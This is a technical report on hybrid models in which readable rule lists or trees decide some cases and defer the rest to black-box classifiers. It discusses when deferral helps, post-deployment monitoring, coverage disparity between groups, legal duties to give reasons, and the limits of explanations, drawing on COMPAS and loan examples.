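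On COMPAS and Heloc, four very different models reach almost the same accuracy, which suggests that the features contain little more predictive information. On Phishing, all three black boxes beat the tree by about two points, so a single tree misses a real pattern. On Churn, where the task is to predict which customers will leave, TabPFN avoids about a third of XGBoost's errors, so the errors that remain after trying one black box aren't necessarily noise. These figures cover all test cases, and a developer would want the same comparison within each deferred region.

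None of these tests can detect information that is missing from the data. Outcomes that look like noise with one set of features may be predictable with another. In the artificial dataset from Schwartz and colleagues, for example, the black box is always right on half of the cases because it has information about the labels that the tree lacks. When the black box has extra inputs, such as a vendor's private data, matched pairs have to match on those inputs too. If adding a feature such as current employment improves every model in D, the region needed better data more than a black box.

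If D turns out to be mostly noise, deferring its cases to the black box gains almost nothing. The front end could predict these cases itself and report the 45% error rate beside each prediction, or the lender could send the applications to a loan officer. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* that sending cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those same cases. In D, the officer would have to be right more than 57% of the time, which is the black box's accuracy there. An officer who can ask for more documents may manage that, but one who sees only the same features probably won't.

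### After deployment

A rule tests only a few features, so an input can match it and still be unlike anything in the training data. The first COMPAS rule predicts that people aged 30 or over with no prior crimes will not reoffend. If the court starts receiving records from a county that seals old convictions, people with long criminal histories will appear to have none, and the rule will cover them. Coverage will rise while accuracy falls, and the system will not send these cases to the black box just because they are unfamiliar.

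Research on selective prediction, where a model answers only when it seems confident, has found a similar problem. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes tests on corrupted photographs and on cancer images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. As the inputs moved further from the training data, accuracy for a given share of cases answered fell further below what a perfect choice of cases would achieve. The models gave wrong answers confidently, and abstaining no longer separated easy inputs from hard ones.

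*Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tests networks that look for glaucoma in photographs of the eye and can defer to an expert. With added visual noise, one method consistently deferred images it would have classified correctly. On real photographs from a camera that was not in the training data, no method classified well enough to make deferral worth testing. The boundaries in both studies depend on neural networks rather than readable rules, so the studies are only indirect evidence about front ends. One advantage of rules is that a reader can see which features they ignore.

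A separate novelty check can catch some of these cases. Yu and colleagues predict whether a river will be warm enough to harm salmon. They measure how far each day's weather and river conditions are from the training data, allowing for the spread and correlation of the features, and treat a day as unfamiliar if it is farther away than 95% of the training days. They give an unfamiliar day an estimated error risk of at least 50%, which usually sends it to a human reviewer. The check needs no outcomes, so it works from the first day at a new site.

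At ten new river stations, however, the check flagged every day, so the system sent everything for review. This had the lowest cost at eight of the stations, but only assuming that reviewers made no mistakes and had unlimited time. The check detected that the stations were different but did not identify which of their days were risky.

A hybrid should send unfamiliar cases to a person, because there is no particular reason to trust a black box trained on the same data to get them right. The check that identifies these cases should also be readable. If a hidden distance score can exempt some people from a rule, the rule no longer fully explains the decisions. Simple limits, such as the range of ages in the training data, are cruder but avoid this problem.

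A developer can monitor several things, some of them without waiting for outcomes:

| What to monitor | Needs outcomes? | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, in total and for each rule | no | the mix of inputs has changed |
| Share of unfamiliar inputs | no | rules are deciding cases unlike the training data |
| Disagreement between the front end and the black box on covered cases | no | one of the models is making new mistakes |
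| Error rate of each rule | yes | the rule no longer holds |
| Both models' error rates in each deferred region | yes | the black box's advantage has changed |

Coverage is the quickest to check. At 85% coverage, the lender's front end should decide about 828 to 872 of the next 1,000 applications. A count outside that range is a reason to check which rules changed. Changes in error rates take longer to detect. A rule with 500 cases and a 4% error rate should make about 20 errors, but chance could easily raise that to 28, so a rise to 6% might go unnoticed at first.

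Some changes leave the inputs unchanged. In a recession, for example, applicants with the same incomes and debts might default more often. Coverage and novelty would stay the same, and only outcomes would reveal the problem. Priye and colleagues tested monitoring on such a change in a system that sorts users' requests. The monitoring detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. With a 5% shift, fresh labels restored the system's precision, but only by roughly halving its coverage. With a 10% shift, the recalibrated system stopped answering.

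Outcomes can also be missing for the cases that matter. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so the error rates in a region may describe only the people it approved. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's error when outcomes are selectively missing and the inputs have also shifted. On intensive-care records, its estimates were closer to the truth than those from methods that correct for only one of the two problems. The method assumes that the recorded features explain which outcomes are missing. This assumption would fail if a loan officer refused people because of something unrecorded in an interview.

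The black box can change too, especially if a vendor updates it. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, study human experts whose reliability varies over time, and find that a system defers more effectively if it considers each expert's recent results. A lender could similarly test every new version of the black box on the latest labelled cases from region C before letting it decide any more cases from that region.

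## Checking whether the boundary is arbitrary or unequal

Fresh labelled cases can show whether the black box does better in the regions that one particular hybrid defers, but not whether an equally accurate hybrid would have deferred the same people. Checking region by region can also miss deferrals that fall mostly on one demographic group.

In the toy example from Ferry and colleagues, four hybrids make the same predictions but cover different regions of a square divided into 36 cells. A complex model can give each cell its own label, while a simple model must give one label to each block of four cells in the middle. If all four cells in a block have the same true label, either model can label them correctly, so the front end can cover the block or defer it without changing any prediction. The predictions alone therefore don't determine where a black box is "needed".

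Accuracy can't be used to choose between such hybrids either. The error bound that Ferry and colleagues use to look for the best coverage doesn't help, because it is the same for any two regions that hold the same share of cases, even if they contain entirely different people.

Real hybrids rarely agree on every prediction, but many are so close in accuracy that a developer has little reason to prefer one. Jabbar Zare and colleagues propose two measures for this situation, one for individuals and one for groups.

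### Arbitrariness for one person

The first measure, interpretability coverage arbitrariness (ICA), starts with a set of near-optimal hybrids and the share of them that cover a person x:

ICF(x) = (near-optimal hybrids that cover x) / (all near-optimal hybrids).

The arbitrariness of that person's treatment is then

ICA(x) = 1 − 2 × |ICF(x) − 1/2|.

With 100 near-optimal hybrids, the calculation runs as follows:

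| Hybrids that cover the person | ICF | ICA | Chance that two random hybrids disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 | about a half |
| 80 | 0.8 | 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 | about a third |
| 100 | 1 | 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 | zero |

Someone whom only 20 hybrids cover also scores 0.4, because ICA measures how much the hybrids disagree, not which side has the majority. A developer who wants to know whether a black box is needed should therefore also look at ICF. If half of the near-optimal hybrids cover a person, it is hard to argue that the person needs a black box, although those hybrids could be less accurate for that person and make up for it elsewhere. If none of them do, the case for needing a black box is stronger, but it still applies to only one kind of front end. Hybrids that share a pool of 230 short candidate rules and stop at 50% coverage may all defer someone whom a longer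 list would cover.

### Disparity between groups

The second measure, interpretability coverage disparity (ICD), is the coverage of the best-covered group minus the coverage of the worst-covered one. Suppose a hybrid handles 1,000 cases, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. The front end covers 420 cases from group A (70%) and 120 from group B (30%). The ICD is 0.4, or 40 percentage points, but this gap isn't visible in the overall coverage of 54%. With three or more groups, the ICD reflects only the highest and lowest coverage and doesn't identify which groups have them, so a developer should publish each group's coverage too.

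The COMPAS rule list from the start of this report has a large disparity by age, covering 42.7% of people overall but nobody under 24. This disparity is visible from the rules. None of the three rules mentions race, so finding a disparity by race requires knowing each person's race and counting how many people in each group the rules cover.

### How the two measures behave in practice

Jabbar Zare and colleagues tested hybrid rule sets, companion rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS (front end first and black box first). They used the COMPAS data with 7,214 records, the Adult income data with 48,842 records and the employment data with 208,358 records. They compared groups by age, gender and race, with at most three groups for each. On each dataset, all the methods used the same candidate rules, and the black box was always a random forest.

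Nobody can list every near-optimal hybrid, so they approximated the set by retraining:

1. They gave each method 10 settings that spread its coverage widely.
2. For each setting, they trained one hybrid on the original training data and 1,000 more on bootstrap samples of it, with a new random seed for every forest. That makes 10,010 hybrids per method on each dataset.
3. They removed duplicates and sorted the rest into four bands of coverage.
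4. Within each band, they kept the hybrids whose training accuracy was at least 99% of the best. If the best was 70% accurate, the cutoff was 69.3%.

They then calculated both measures on held-out data. These hybrids are only a sample, so the full range of near-optimal boundaries could well be wider.

| Coverage | Disparity between groups | Arbitrariness for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| below 25% | lower | generally limited |
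| 25% to 75% | highest, in several cases close to 1 | substantially higher |
| above 75% | falls or levels off | generally limited |

A disparity close to 1 means the front end covers nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another. On COMPAS, in every band of coverage, hybrid rule sets generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of white defendants or others. African-American defendants were therefore more likely to get a prediction that nobody could trace.

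Jabbar Zare and colleagues suspect that the causes are correlations between features, outcomes and group membership, but they leave this for future work. On COMPAS, a rule for people over 30 with no prior crimes covers many cases accurately. If one group is younger or has more recorded arrests, a rule like that will cover fewer of its members, even though it doesn't mention the group.

To check the pattern in the table, they tested whether disparity changed significantly from each band to the next. Each method has nine combinations of dataset and attribute. This is how many of them showed a significant rise followed by a fall or a plateau, for two definitions of "near-optimal":

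| Method | Within 1% of the best | Within 5% of the best |
|---|---|---|
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| HybridCORELS, front end first | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Hybrid rule set | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Companion rule list | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The pattern is consistent, but arithmetic explains part of it. With two equally large groups and 10% coverage, the disparity can't exceed 20 points, which occurs when the front end covers 20% of one group and none of the other. At 50% coverage it can reach 100 points. Low coverage also limits average arbitrariness, since a person whom few hybrids cover can't score high. A disparity of 15 points at 10% coverage is three-quarters of the maximum, though it may look small. A developer should therefore compare the measured gap with the largest gap possible at that coverage.

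A coverage band such as 25% to 50% mixes hybrids that cover a quarter of people with hybrids that cover half, so some of the measured arbitrariness comes from differences in how many people they cover rather than which people. Small sets of hybrids make arbitrariness look lower than it is. With only ten hybrids, a person whose true chance of coverage is one half scores about 0.75 on average instead of 1. The high-coverage bands had relatively few near-optimal hybrids at the 1% cutoff, which may explain some of the low arbitrariness there.

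None of this fully explains the disparities close to 1. Moderate coverage makes such a gap possible, but the gap occurs only if the front end's boundary separates two groups almost exactly.

### Limiting the disparity during training

Near-optimal hybrids with similar coverage often had very different disparities, so a developer can look for one with a small disparity. Jabbar Zare and colleagues added a limit η on the disparity in the training data to HybridCORELS. The search applies this limit in the same way as the minimum coverage, so the proof of optimality still holds. The search can always start from a single rule that gives everyone the majority prediction, which meets both constraints because it has full coverage and no disparity.

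With η = 0.05, the limit worked on held-out data too. On COMPAS, the median and maximum disparities fell substantially for age, gender and race. Rule lists grew slightly longer in some settings and stayed the same length in many others. Accuracy fell slightly in some settings and rose in a few. In a separate test on COMPAS with gender as the attribute, accuracy hardly changed even at η = 0.01. These comparisons leave out constrained hybrids that failed the accuracy cutoff, so they show that good hybrids with low disparity exist, but not that every run will produce one.

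The limit often reduced differences in the predictions as well, although the training did not require it. Jabbar Zare and colleagues used two standard fairness measures. Statistical parity disparity is the largest gap between groups in the share of people whom the hybrid predicts will reoffend. Equal opportunity disparity is the same gap among people who did reoffend. For black-box-first HybridCORELS in the highest band of coverage, tightening η from 0.25 to 0.05 cut the average statistical parity disparity from about 0.22 to 0.16 and the average equal opportunity disparity from about 0.25 to 0.18. Across all levels of coverage the effect was modest, and in some settings there was little or none.

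Arbitrariness hardly changed. One front end can cover 60% of men and 60% of women while another that is equally accurate covers a different 60% of each. Limiting arbitrariness in a similar way would be difficult, because measuring it requires comparing many hybrids and training produces one at a time.

Equal coverage by race and by gender can also hide gaps in smaller groups. Suppose there are equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and the front end covers all the Black women and white men but nobody else. Coverage is 50% for each race and each gender, so both disparities are zero.

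### Whether coverage should be equal

Equal coverage may not be fair if simple rules work better for one group than for another. In the earlier loan example, the front end deferred region C to the black box, which cut the error rate there from 40% to 10%. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants are newcomers to the country, with half of them in region A and the other half making up all of region C. The front end then covers 50% of newcomers and 100% of everyone else.

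The lender has several options. The last column adds up the errors, 0.05 for each deferral and 10 for an extra leaf:

| Option | Newcomers covered | Others covered | Errors | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer C | 50% | 100% | 105 | 112.5 |
| Predict C with the current tree | 100% | 100% | 150 | 150 |
| Defer B, C and D | 50% | 50% | 98 | 123 |
| Add a leaf that splits C, defer nobody | 100% | 100% | 110 | 120 |

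Without a limit on disparity, deferring C is the best option. A limit of five points rules that out, and adding a leaf becomes the best option. Newcomers in C then get readable decisions, but there are five more errors, all among newcomers. Here the disparity was a sign that the tree was too small to describe that group, and the lender had to find a better rule to meet the limit.

The limit can also backfire. If the extra leaf counted as 14 errors instead of 10, the best permitted option would be to defer B, C and D, so another 350 applicants would lose their readable decisions and no newcomer would gain one. If no readable rule worked in C, covering it would mean 45 more errors, again all among newcomers. Most people would probably accept unequal coverage in that case.

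A deferred person may well be better off. A newcomer in C could reasonably prefer the black box, which is much less likely to get the decision wrong. But an applicant in region D gives up a readable decision for a gain in accuracy so small that it could be chance. Before citing accuracy to defend a disparity, a developer should therefore compare both models on held-out cases from the group that the front end defers more often.

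That defense looks weak on COMPAS, where the 15 rules from Frost and colleagues covered almost every case with hardly any loss of accuracy. If the same is true within each group, then a hybrid that deferred African-American defendants to the black box more often gave them little or no extra accuracy. But an average over all defendants can't show whether it is true within each group, because the black box might still help one of them.

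How much people gain from coverage is also uncertain. Jabbar Zare and colleagues propose user studies to test whether wider coverage of disadvantaged groups helps people in those groups understand decisions. They also suggest that deferral might carry a privacy risk, because an attacker could try to infer personal data from both models instead of one, but they haven't tested this.

### Reasons owed to people the black box refuses

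In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant reasons, whichever model made the decision. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and to describe accurately the factors they actually used. They don't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. If a lender combines a scoring system with human judgment, the reasons must come from the part that the applicant failed, or from both parts if the score fell in a "gray band" and a person then refused the application. By analogy, someone whom the front end defers and the black box refuses should get reasons that include the black box's actual factors, since an approximate explanation might name the wrong ones. The CFPB has withdrawn a circular about such notices when lenders use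 complex algorithms (America's Credit Unions, *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*), but the duty remains in force.

Whether unequal deferral is unlawful is a separate question. In April 2026 the CFPB removed the "effects test" from its credit rules, effective July 21, 2026. Its *12 CFR Part 1002* page states that the underlying law does not recognize disparate-impact liability. On that view, the unequal effect alone would not make it unlawful to defer one group far more often than another. A guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, warns that courts may not agree with the change.

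The EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that significantly affect a person and are based on listed high-risk systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). A July 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed to December 2, 2027 the rules that classify these systems. Because the right depends on that classification, an applicant probably can't rely on it in December 2026, even though the amendment didn't postpone the right itself. Even once the rules apply, most systems already in use will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc argues that the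 right will have limited practical effect, partly because the EU's data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

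## What the front end's explanations leave out

When a front end makes a decision, it can give the person affected an exact reason, but that reason covers less than people may assume. Its reason for deferring a case covers even less.

### What a matching rule explains

In the COMPAS example, the 45-year-old with two prior crimes can be certain which rule matched and that everyone else who matches it gets the same prediction. That makes the rule a sufficient explanation, but it doesn't explain why people over 30 with short records tend not to reoffend. The rule would be the same whether age matters in itself or older people are more likely to have steady jobs.

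Readers can easily mistake a rule or a weight for a cause. Rafique and colleagues read a cause into the weights of their childhood illness model, which link a later start on semisolid food to better health. They describe one child's late start as "helpful" for the child's health. The weights show only that the two go together in the survey, and parents may also change how they feed a child who is already ill. Starting semisolid food later could therefore change the model's prediction without affecting the child's health.

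The 45-year-old also can't tell from the rule whether the prediction is right. When Heile and colleagues trained a tree on COMPAS data, 31.6% of its predictions on covered cases were wrong, and each of those came with an exact explanation. Publishing each rule's error rate would help, but the rate is an average over everyone who matches the rule. The rules also don't show how the random forest decides the cases it receives.

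An exact explanation can hide the pattern behind a prediction. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) gives the example of a tree learning the boundary y = x. Each question in the tree compares one feature with a fixed number, so it must approximate the diagonal with many small steps. Suppose borrowers default when their debts exceed their savings. An applicant with savings of 11,000 and debts of 12,000 might be given the explanation "savings between 10,000 and 11,500, debts above 11,500, refuse". If the applicant paid off 600, the tree would approve the loan, although their debts would still exceed their savings. The paper considers such a tree no more informative than the weights of a neural network. That is fair for the tree as a whole, but it seems too harsh for a single decision, since the applicant can still follow the path.

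### Why "no rule matched" is a thin reason

The front end sent the 22-year-old with one prior crime to the forest because none of the three rules matched. That is the complete reason, but it doesn't show whether the forest is better at such cases or the algorithm just stopped adding rules.

*Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) distinguishes two reasons for a model to decline to answer. The case may be ambiguous, with evidence for more than one answer, or it may be an outlier, unlike the training data. The explanation "no rule matched" could mean either. A hybrid can also defer because another model makes fewer errors.

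The paper adds that people can sometimes accept an unexplained refusal to answer, because declining is the cautious choice. That reasoning doesn't apply to a hybrid, because the 22-year-old still gets a prediction, and it comes from the black-box model.

A tree explains a deferral more fully because each deferring leaf has its own path of answers. In the bird example from Schwartz and colleagues, seven answers about the bill and feathers lead to "leaf 164: defer". The path shows which birds the tree defers, but not why the tree fails on them.

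The training algorithm already produces some of the missing information when it compares the two models' errors in each leaf. A developer could publish that comparison with every deferral, preferably computed on held-out cases.

In the loan example, the lender deferred both region C and region D when the deferral price was 0.01. Applicants in both regions would be told only that the black box had decided. A fuller record would show how different the two deferrals are:

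| | Region C | Region D |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | 150 | 100 |
| Simple model's error rate | 40% | 45% |
| Black box's error rate | 10% | 43% |
| Gap, with a rough 95% interval | 30 points (21 to 39) | 2 points (−12 to 16) |
| Best readable alternative | one extra leaf, 13% errors | none tried |

The intervals assume that the two models' errors are independent. The last row matters as much as the gap, because it would show an applicant in C that the black box, though much better than the current tree, is only slightly better than a tree with one more leaf.

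For a rule list, the record could also include the smallest change that would have made a rule match. The 22-year-old meets the third rule's condition on prior crimes and fails only the one on age, so the smallest change is being 30 or over. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (2022) produces similar explanations for opaque systems by approximating the decision to reject. Its explanations of this kind were simple but missed some relevant features. With readable rules, a developer can work out the change exactly, but the change still wouldn't explain why the list has no rule for people under 24.

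### Coverage counts cases, not stakes

Coverage is a share of cases, with every case weighted equally, so a routine approval adds as much to it as a refusal that causes someone to lose a home.

A system can have high coverage and accuracy and still miss the patients it is supposed to find. In one thyroid dataset, only 6.1% of patients are ill. The trees that Schwartz and colleagues selected decide every test case themselves, so coverage is 100%. Their accuracy is 93.9%, the same as a tree would get by always answering "healthy", so they may miss every ill patient. The random forest was slightly less accurate, at 92.6%, but it could still have found some of them, which neither coverage nor accuracy would show.

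A developer should therefore break coverage down by the system's final decision and by the cost of an error. Suppose a lender's front end decides 850 of 1,000 applications, and a wrong decision on a large loan costs 20 times as much as one on a small loan:

| Applications | Total | Decided by the front end | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| Approved | 840 | 800 | 95% |
| Refused | 160 | 50 | 31% |
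| Small loans | 700 | 690 | 99% |
| Large loans | 300 | 160 | 53% |
| All, weighted by cost | 6,700 | 3,890 | 58% |

The last row counts each small loan once and each large loan 20 times. The 85% figure is correct, but more than two-thirds of the people this lender refuses get no readable reason. For the census model with no positive rule, the same breakdown would show 0% coverage for predictions of a high income.

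An operator can also raise coverage without making any difficult decision more readable. Suppose the lender starts counting 1,000 applications from people outside the area it serves, and adds a rule that refuses them. Coverage rises from 85% to 92.5%. Coverage among refusals rises from 31% to 91%, so breaking coverage down by outcome doesn't solve the problem. With 14,000 such applications, overall coverage would reach 99%. This could also happen by accident, for example if a comparison website began sending the lender applications that had no chance of approval.

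Weighting cases by how much a wrong answer matters helps if errors on ineligible applicants matter very little, but the lender may be the one who sets the weights. The number of opaque refusals is harder to manipulate with easy cases. It stayed at 110 when the lender added them, so the lender should publish it next to the percentages.

A developer could also change the training objective to reflect the stakes of each decision. *Abstaining Machine Learning* suggests different penalties for different outcomes. Because missing a cancer is worse than a false alarm, the penalty for declining to classify a benign tumor could be higher than for a malignant one. That makes sense if a doctor examines the cases the model declines. In a hybrid, though, it would send more malignant cases to the black box. A developer who wants readable reasons for the most serious decisions would have to reverse the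 penalties, then check how many extra errors this causes.

### Using an explainer on the deferred cases

Wang and Lin suggest that their hybrid could fill this gap as a "pre-step for a black-box explainer". The rules would classify the cases they cover, the black box would predict the rest, and a tool such as LIME would explain the black box's predictions. In their census example, only 28.4% of people would then need an approximate explanation.

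Those explanations are only approximate. Wang and Lin themselves point out that different explainers, or one explainer with different settings, can explain the same prediction differently. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation even when the prediction stays the same. The front end limits how many people these problems affect, but they may be the people whose cases are hardest to approximate with a simple model.

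A hybrid also creates a problem for LIME and SHAP, which test how a model responds to altered versions of a case. To explain the forest's prediction for the 22-year-old, they might change the age to 45 and record the forest's new prediction. But the third rule makes the prediction for 45-year-olds with one prior crime, so the explanation would partly describe how the forest classifies people the hybrid never sends to it.

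Choosing a good explainer is also difficult. Selbæk and Hammer found that the best method depends on how strongly the features are related to each other. They also deliberately damaged some explanations and found that the damaged versions scored better on several common quality measures. Instead of relying on those measures, a developer should test how well the explanations reproduce the black box's predictions, using only deferred cases.

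Even an honest operator faces these problems, and a dishonest one can deliberately produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers for the COMPAS data that predicted purely from race on real cases but led LIME and SHAP to give innocent-looking reasons for the predictions. They got similar results with data on crime in communities and with German credit data, where the classifiers used gender instead of race.

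In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) showed that the same can be done to a whole model. They started with black boxes that treated groups unequally and searched for rule lists that made nearly the same predictions but looked considerably fairer. Such a list could look just like a front end, but a front end makes the decisions for the cases it covers. An auditor can check whether a published list does this by running covered cases through the live system. If even one output contradicts the rules, the published list is not the one in use.

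Later work suggests that this kind of deception is hard to detect from the explanations alone. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a misleading explanation can also fit cases it was not built to explain, and can carry over to other black boxes. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that the deception remains possible even when everyone can see the predictions, as long as the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

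Some newer explainers resist the known attacks better. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested SHAP and its own method on a model built to hide its use of race. SHAP ranked race as the most important feature in only 4% of explanations, while the new method did so in 90.5%. SHAP ranked race second in another 40.5%, so a suspicious auditor might still have noticed something. The result is encouraging, but the attack was aimed at older explainers, and someone might design another for the new method.

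Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, would test how the black box behaves instead of using an explainer. Shen argues that people can trust a model without understanding how it works if they can run it freely and measure its results, as doctors do with electrocardiogram machines. For deferred cases, the result to measure would be the black box's held-out error rate in each region. This is more reliable than an approximate explanation, and anyone with access to the model and labelled cases can check it. But an error rate describes a group, so a refused applicant can't learn from it which factors counted against them.

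### What people do with readable models

Rafique and colleagues surveyed people about the choice between accuracy and readability. They report 72 subjects in their introduction and 71 in their results section. The subjects were mainly graduate students and workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Rafique and colleagues taught the subjects how a linear model and a hybrid work, then asked them to classify one case with a simple linear model. They excluded the ten people who failed, which left 61.

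The survey asked how much accuracy people would give up if they had to use an interpretable model to predict which customers would stay. The largest group would accept a loss of at most 5%. A few people would accept no loss, and a few would accept a loss of any size.

Each person then chose between a black box, a linear model that lost as much accuracy as they had said they could tolerate, and a hybrid with half that loss and 50% coverage. When the researchers cut the hybrid's loss to a quarter, more people chose it. Rafique and colleagues conclude that almost half of the users were willing to trade some accuracy for interpretability.

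Nobody in the survey had used the system they were asked about. They also answered from the operator's side of a low-stakes business problem, and someone waiting for a bail decision might answer differently. The ten people excluded, 14% of the total, couldn't use a simple linear model right after a lesson, although some may not have been paying attention.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) provides the best evidence on whether readers catch a model's mistakes. In its four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some could see the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and nearly all the predictions were identical, so differences in behavior came from how the researchers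 presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price was far too high:

| Experiment | People | What was different | Did people who saw the weights correct the price less? |
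|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original New York prices | yes |
| 2 | 750 | prices scaled down to typical US levels | yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | people first made their own estimates, without the model | no clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | about half saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

In three of the four experiments, seeing how the model worked made people worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms because the weights gave them too much to look at. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, because a simple warning removed the effect.

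The researchers could see from the weights that the model valued bathrooms too highly, so they chose a test apartment that would expose the problem. A readable front end may therefore be more useful to an auditor who studies the rules in advance than to a caseworker who sees one explanation at a time. The experiments suggest warning caseworkers about unusual cases and asking for their own judgment before showing them the prediction. The evidence is indirect, since the subjects were members of the public and the model was a linear formula, not a rule list or a tree.

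More recent studies also give mixed results:

- **Confidence.** *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared three styles of explanation. Among people in the high-accuracy group, rules led to the highest confidence of the three, at 4.07, but task scores went from 2.27 before the explanation to 2.23 after it.
- **Accuracy of the explanation.** *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. The numbers who could then state the model's rule were 14, 17, 4 and 2. With fully correct explanations, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the model's decisions, but only 12 of them could state the rule.

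In the last study, few people learned the rule from explanations that were 70% correct, which is a reason to be careful with explainers for deferred cases. The study also shows that someone can predict a model quite well while believing a false account of how it works.

Experts may benefit more. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which transparent algorithms helped experts follow accurate advice and reject inaccurate advice. Together, the studies are good evidence that people can predict a small, clear model more easily, but not that they reliably notice when it is wrong.

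All of these models were either fully readable or fully opaque. The same is true of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), in which people made 20 predictions and could choose to rely on a model. Some saw plots of the model's internal structure, and others saw nothing of its logic. No published study seems to have examined how people use a system that explains only some of its decisions. Caseworkers might check the deferred cases more carefully because no reason is given, or they might trust the covered cases too much because of the explanation. An experiment could test this by showing all participants the same predictions and telling only half the participants which predictions came from the rules.

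### What a thin reason still allows

According to *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, a decision is contestable when the person affected can examine the reasoning, find a specific point of disagreement and base a challenge on it. When the rules are public, the decision to defer can meet this standard even if the only explanation given is "no rule matched".

Suppose the court's records show a 31-year-old with four prior crimes, one of which was committed by someone else with the same name. The COMPAS list defers this person to the forest. If the record showed three prior crimes, the third rule would apply and predict no reoffending. The person can see from the list that correcting the record will change the result. If a neural network chose which cases to defer, the person could still correct the record, but couldn't tell beforehand whether it would make a difference.

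People can also challenge the boundary itself. Anyone can see that the COMPAS list has no rule for people under 24 and ask the court to justify that. If the court agrees to add one, it can put the new rule at the end of the list, just before the line that defers to the forest. The rule then affects only people who match it and would otherwise have been deferred. Retraining an opaque router, by contrast, could move anyone across the boundary.

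This reply is convincing for the decision to defer, but not for the forest's prediction. A deferred person usually wants to dispute the outcome, and seeing why the case went to the forest helps with that only if the person can argue that the forest shouldn't have decided it. An applicant in region D could make that argument using the fuller record, which shows no clear advantage for the black box there.
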